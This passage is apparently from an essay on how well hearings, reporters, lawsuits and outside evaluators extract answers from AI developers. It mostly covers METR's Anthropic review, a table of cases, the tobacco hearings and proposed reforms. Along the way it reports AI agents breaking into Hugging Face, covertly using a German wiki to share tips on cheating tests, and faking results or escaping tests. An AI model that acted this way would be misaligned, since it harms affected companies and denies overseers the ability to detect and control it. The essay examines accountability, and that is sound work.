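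The company told NPR that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expected the relationships to deepen, and that evaluators could ask to speak to more people. It has some reason to go slowly, since an outsider with an employee's access could leak a model's design to a competitor, but Altman presumably knew that when he made the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reasonably argues that the agreements do not amount to employee-level access, though they may satisfy a looser pledge that developers made to the White House, and OpenAI deserves credit for signing them voluntarily.

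Anthropic has done more, and METR's first results show what such access can uncover. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research greatly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

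The public statement was not false, since Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low. But the statement would have given readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own staff had. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. An interviewer who asked Amodei about the threshold would have had only the public version to work from.

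Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's lead. METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled is responsive, specific and new, but scores only three because nobody outside can check it.

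Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, METR shares a building with people who work at those companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gave as a precedent, have legal authority to work inside banks, and a bank cannot make them leave. METR's finding on the early warning threshold suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic tells it, but METR still lacks a bank supervisor's authority.

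The limit on what Transluce may publish could be the most important. It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report the results only to the company and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was also internal. If Transluce found another internal model planning a similar attack, its agreement would not let it publish the finding.

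## What makes questioning effective, and what makes it theatre?

How much the public learns from questioning AI developers depends on more than who asks the questions. Outside investigators can spend weeks at a developer and still be unable to publish their findings, while a reporter can publish a leaked contract within days. Some questioning is theatre, which looks like scrutiny but produces no checkable information and has no consequences.

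### The cases side by side

The table shows the best answer each questioner obtained, with its score out of five on the answer test.

| Questioner | Question | Best answer obtained | Score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joanna Stern, interview | Did Sora learn from Shutterstock? | Yes | 4 | None known |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast | How much do AI coding tools speed up work? | Perhaps 15% to 20% | 4 | None known |
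| Stephen Morris, interview | What explains Google DeepMind's gains? | AI that helps to improve itself | 2 | None known |
| Kelsey Piper, leaked documents | Could people leaving OpenAI lose vested equity? | Exit papers had contained such a provision | 5 | OpenAI dropped the policy |
| Jeff Horwitz, leaked document | Are these Meta's chatbot rules? | Yes | 5 | Meta removed the passages on romance with children |
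| Senator Kennedy, hearing | Does Sam Altman make a lot of money? | He had "no equity in OpenAI" | 4 | OpenAI later disclosed an indirect interest |
| Senator Shoebridge, hearing | Has Meta taken all public posts since 2007? | "Correct" | 4 | A critical committee report |
| Senate Banking Committee, hearing | Are smugglers taking Nvidia's chips to China? | Jensen Huang believed so | 3 | Calls for further subpoenas |
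| Senator Hawley, invitation to a hearing | Would Altman testify? | He declined | 0 | Outside experts testified instead |
| Five senators, letter of 2024 | Could the government test OpenAI's next major model? | Yes, under an agreement then in negotiation | 5 | A government institute tested o1 |
| Greg Casar and colleagues, letter | When did OpenAI notice the break-in? | 19 July | 4 | A second letter, with no fuller reply made public |
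| Swiss citizens' assembly | None to a developer, as far as its report shows | None | Not scored | 20 proposals |
| Anthropic's 2023 public experiment | What did the company do with the votes? | It trained a test model and published the data | 4 | One new principle for Claude 3 |
| Authors suing Anthropic | How many pirated books did it download? | More than seven million | 5 | A $1.5 billion settlement |
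| Alabama's attorney general, subpoena | Which intrusions have OpenAI's models made? | Not public | Not scored | None public so far |
| METR and Redwood Research, invited review | How many agents attacked Hugging Face? | About 700 | 5 | It corrected early accounts |

These are mostly well-known cases with both a question and an answer on record, so they are a poor sample. They leave out the reporter whose emails a press office ignored and the leaked memo that an editor couldn't verify and never published. Listing only the best answer also makes the questioners look more effective than they were, since Stern got three zeros in the same interview and Casar's letter contained dozens of other questions.

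### Five conditions

Five conditions might explain why some questions get better answers: legal power to compel a response, access to documents beforehand, repeated follow-up, technical knowledge, and consequences for refusing to answer. None of them is present in every successful case.

Legal power helped the authors who sued Anthropic. The company was unlikely to volunteer a count of its pirated books, but a court could demand the evidence. However, Piper and Horwitz scored just as well with no legal power, while Huang scored only three under oath. Governments can also compel companies to hand over information that the public never sees. California has subpoenaed OpenAI too, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and the company's answers to the state subpoenas do not appear to be public.

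A questioner who has a document can ask the company to plainly confirm or deny its contents. Meta could hardly dispute rules that Horwitz had already read. Evidence helped the Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman much less in September 2026, when they asked OpenAI about traces of its agents on more than ten websites. OpenAI did not directly address how many sites its agents had used, or explain why it had kept quiet for months. Evidence makes it harder for a company to deny what the questioner already knows, but the company can still withhold other information.

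A follow-up question can get a careless or ambiguous answer corrected, but it is much less useful when a company has already decided not to answer. In the Australian Senate, Meta's witness corrected a wrong answer after a second senator described the practice in question precisely. Follow-ups failed in two separate interviews, where OpenAI executives declined to say whether Sora was trained on YouTube videos. They also failed for Casar, whose second letter listed nine unanswered matters.

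Technical knowledge helped Patel, who cited an experiment that ruled out the easy reply. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar used the company's own research to challenge its account of what its models believed, but Anthropic said little about the results of its follow-up tests. Stern's best question needed no expertise. Knowledge probably matters more after the reply, when someone has to notice that a confident answer contains no information.

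The effect of a consequence for refusal is harder to isolate. Huang turned down one Senate invitation in June 2026 and testified in December, after a scandal had made his absence more damaging, although other pressures had changed too. Altman declined Hawley's invitation, and no subpoena followed. The senators' 2024 letter is a counterexample, because OpenAI answered it despite facing no penalty for ignoring it. But OpenAI was already negotiating an agreement on government testing and had good reason to mention it.

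Documents have the strongest record of the five. Four of the five top scores in the table involved internal records, and the exception was the question about government testing, which OpenAI was happy to answer. But the answer test favours documents, because its fifth point requires later evidence, which documents often supply. The sample also favours them, because leaks that lead nowhere rarely become famous stories.

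### One company in the summer of 2026

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the summer of 2026, when several kinds of questioner approached OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in within a few weeks.

Reporters were the first to learn how slowly OpenAI had noticed. By 25 July, Reuters had reported, from inside sources, that the company did not notice for a week. Six days later, the chair and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee asked for a briefing, citing that article in the footnotes to the letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. Casar's letter of 10 August asked for the date. OpenAI's own timeline, published on 26 August, broadly supported the Reuters report.

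Hugging Face had less need to ask, because it held its own records of the attack. It published a reconstruction on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's report. Hugging Face recovered around 17,600 attacker actions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Forlini found OpenAI's report notably less technical, with none of the code that Hugging Face had included.

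The most useful comparison is on the question of whether anything similar had happened before. Casar's August letter asked OpenAI about other incidents in which its agents had affected companies "in similar ways". Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that, by the time of the letter, agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Representative Pat Ryan, who signed the letter, later wrote that OpenAI had refused to answer.

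OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters published it. Reuters had strong circumstantial evidence and accounts from unnamed employees who said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff, and it did not say when it learned of the episode.

The European Commission then said that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. If it had, that would be good evidence for the value of a legal duty with penalties. But the Commission would not say when the report arrived, and OpenAI may have filed it after the press had the story.

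OpenAI could also have argued that the question's wording didn't cover the episode, because Casar's examples were breaking into internal systems and copying proprietary information, and posting on an open wiki was neither. OpenAI said publicly that the episode resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed. A question about any outside website that its agents had written to without permission would have been harder to avoid.

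This is not a controlled comparison, because the questioners asked different things at different times and the later ones could build on what the earlier ones had found. The attorneys general may also know more than everyone else but be unable to say so. Still, much of the new information came from records or people outside OpenAI's control, such as Hugging Face's logs, the wiki's editing history and employees willing to talk. METR and Redwood instead drew on OpenAI's own records for their review, and accepted OpenAI's limits in return.

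### The tobacco executives

The 1994 congressional tobacco hearing shows what public questioning can do when documents come out afterwards. On 14 April, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman. Ron Wyden, another member, asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive. All seven denied it, most using some form of "I believe".

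The denials were almost worthless as information. The US Surgeon General had concluded six years earlier that nicotine was addictive, and the companies had been disputing such findings for years. But the answers were clear enough to check against documents. Within weeks the *New York Times* was reporting on internal papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

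A former law firm employee, Merrell Williams, had secretly copied thousands of the company's papers before the hearing. Lawsuits later produced far more, including tens of millions of pages from a case Minnesota settled in 1998. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but charged none of them with it. Perjury is hard to prosecute when a witness says "I believe", as with Huang's testimony about smuggled chips.

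The denials would score four on the answer test, losing only the point for novelty. Most of that score depends on events outside the committee room. If Williams had copied nothing and the states had not sued, the same seven answers might have helped the industry, because they were sworn statements from its most senior people.

### When theatre is worth having

Defenders of public hearings say a hearing can commit a company to a position, prompt insiders to speak and shift what the public will tolerate. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

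The tobacco hearing committed the companies to a position, in that anyone could later compare their denials with the documents. Such a commitment does not bind future conduct, as Altman's reversal on licensing showed. In June 2026 he urged lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and fund government testing instead, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI asked Congress that September for mandatory national safety rules, including written notice when a model gets around security controls.

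A hearing can leave a useful record even when lawmakers are gentle. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers at Altman's 2025 appearance as "largely friendly and deferential". But the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, the official record, includes an appendix with his replies to senators' written questions, so anyone can compare those replies with what OpenAI did next.

In one good example, a hearing helped insiders to speak. Philip Morris agreed to release two former researchers, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, from their confidentiality agreements after Waxman's subcommittee pressed it to. DeNoble and Mele testified two weeks after the executives appeared, describing experiments in which rats had pressed levers to get nicotine. The company had kept the work from publication and closed the laboratory.

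With AI, insiders have mostly spoken first and senators have responded, rather than the reverse. ABC News linked the senators' demands of September 2026 partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of putting competition ahead of safety. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Hawley's letter to Altman cited public warnings from three Anthropic researchers.

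A committee could copy the request that worked in 1994 by publicly asking a chief executive to release a named former employee, which needs a yes or no answer. According to Constantin, the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October instead asked Altman to protect whistleblowers generally. A company can answer that kind of request with a general assurance.

The claim that hearings shift public norms is the hardest to test. The picture of seven tobacco executives with their right hands raised became a symbol of corporate dishonesty, and supporters of hearings often credit it with turning opinion against the industry. Nobody can say how much the testimony contributed, because smoking had been falling for decades, regulators were already considering action, and Mississippi sued the companies the following month.

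*Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, provides firmer evidence on what committees achieve, though it studied governments rather than companies. It examined seven select committees of the British House of Commons, which scrutinise government departments, between 1997 and 2010. Russell and Benton traced nearly 2,000 recommendations through the government's replies and later actions, and interviewed people on both sides. The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations and implemented a similar share. About a third of those calling for significant policy changes succeeded.

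These figures may overstate committees' influence, because a committee can raise its success rate by asking for small changes or for things ministers already plan to do. British departments are expected to reply to each report, normally within two months, whereas an AI developer can ignore a committee's recommendations unless they become law.

Russell and Benton thought the count missed some of the committees' most important influence. Their interviewees described officials who considered, before making a decision, how they would defend it if a committee called them in. Russell and Benton call this "generating fear". This effect is the best argument for regular public questioning, because even a dull hearing may change conduct if people know another one is coming. The evidence comes from interviews with officials and politicians, not from measured changes in decisions. The effect also depends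 on officials expecting to be called, and AI executives have so far been able to decline.

### Better ways to ask

One reform would let a committee's lawyer do most of the questioning. This would reduce the reliance on five-minute turns, which break up a line of inquiry, and give the job to someone with time to read the documents. In 1933 Ferdinand Pecora, counsel to the Senate Banking Committee, questioned the country's leading bankers after his staff had studied their records. He revealed that J. P. Morgan Jr. and his partners had paid no income tax for two years. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards also used barristers to question some witnesses in 2012 and 2013.

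Pecora had time to question witnesses, but he also had subpoenaed records, so his success can't be attributed to the format alone. In 2018 Republican senators hired a prosecutor, Rachel Mitchell, to question Christine Blasey Ford about her allegation against Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh. They kept the five-minute turns, and Democratic senators spoke in between, so Mitchell could hardly develop a line of questions. House rules already let a committee set aside up to an hour, split equally between the parties, for its staff to question a witness. The main obstacle to using this time is that members would have to give up time on camera.

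A citizens' assembly could gain some legal power by working with a legislative committee. The assembly might choose ten documents it wanted from a company, and the committee would promise to request them, consider a subpoena if the company refused, and publish the result. Nobody appears to have tried this with an AI developer.

Every California county has a civil grand jury, a panel of residents, usually 19, who serve for a year and investigate local public bodies. They can inspect records and seek subpoenas, and officials must answer their findings in writing, usually within 60 or 90 days. The system shows that ordinary people can handle documents and demand replies. But members generally volunteer for the year's work before names are drawn, so retired people are often over-represented. A call for volunteers to join a panel with real power over AI companies would also attract campaigners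 and lobbyists.

Publishing questions in advance, with a running log of the replies, would make it easier to see which questions a developer has not answered. Casar's list of nine unanswered matters was similar, but it came from one of the company's critics and stopped after one round. In Germany the website abgeordnetenwatch.de, which began in Hamburg in 2004, publishes citizens' questions to politicians and the answers, and shows which questions have none. Most questions get a reply, but politicians need votes, which gives them a reason to answer that companies lack.

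For AI, the log could start with known incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. An independent editor could ask the developer in each case the same few questions, such as when it noticed and whom it told, and record the date of any reply. Advance notice suits these questions because an engineer has to look up the answers. A reporter with a leaked memo would still do better to ask without warning.

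Reporters and technical experts can also work together, since reporters often can't interpret the evidence and experts rarely have sources inside the company. The search for OpenAI's agents in September 2026 tested this in practice. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Many had matched strings of text on the German wiki with identical ones left elsewhere at about the same time. Others followed usernames or looked for the agents' oddly specific research questions, including some about cancer rates in Iowa. Some traced the activity to Microsoft servers of a kind that OpenAI sometimes uses.

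The collaboration got a response that researchers' posts alone had not. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the German wiki and five other affected sites, first heard from OpenAI a few hours after Reuters presented its findings to the company. He said the unsigned email about the incident fell well short of what he expected. The University of Toronto, whose link-shortening service the agents had apparently used, also said that OpenAI had contacted it.

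The findings were less certain than a company's own logs would have been. One researcher counted 18 previously undisclosed sites and another group counted 23, and Reuters could not verify every claim. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) explains that volunteers could read what agents had posted on most of the newly found sites but could not tell which company was running them. The method also works only when agents leave public traces. The researchers could not have found anything if the agents had kept to OpenAI's internal systems, where their first message board had been.
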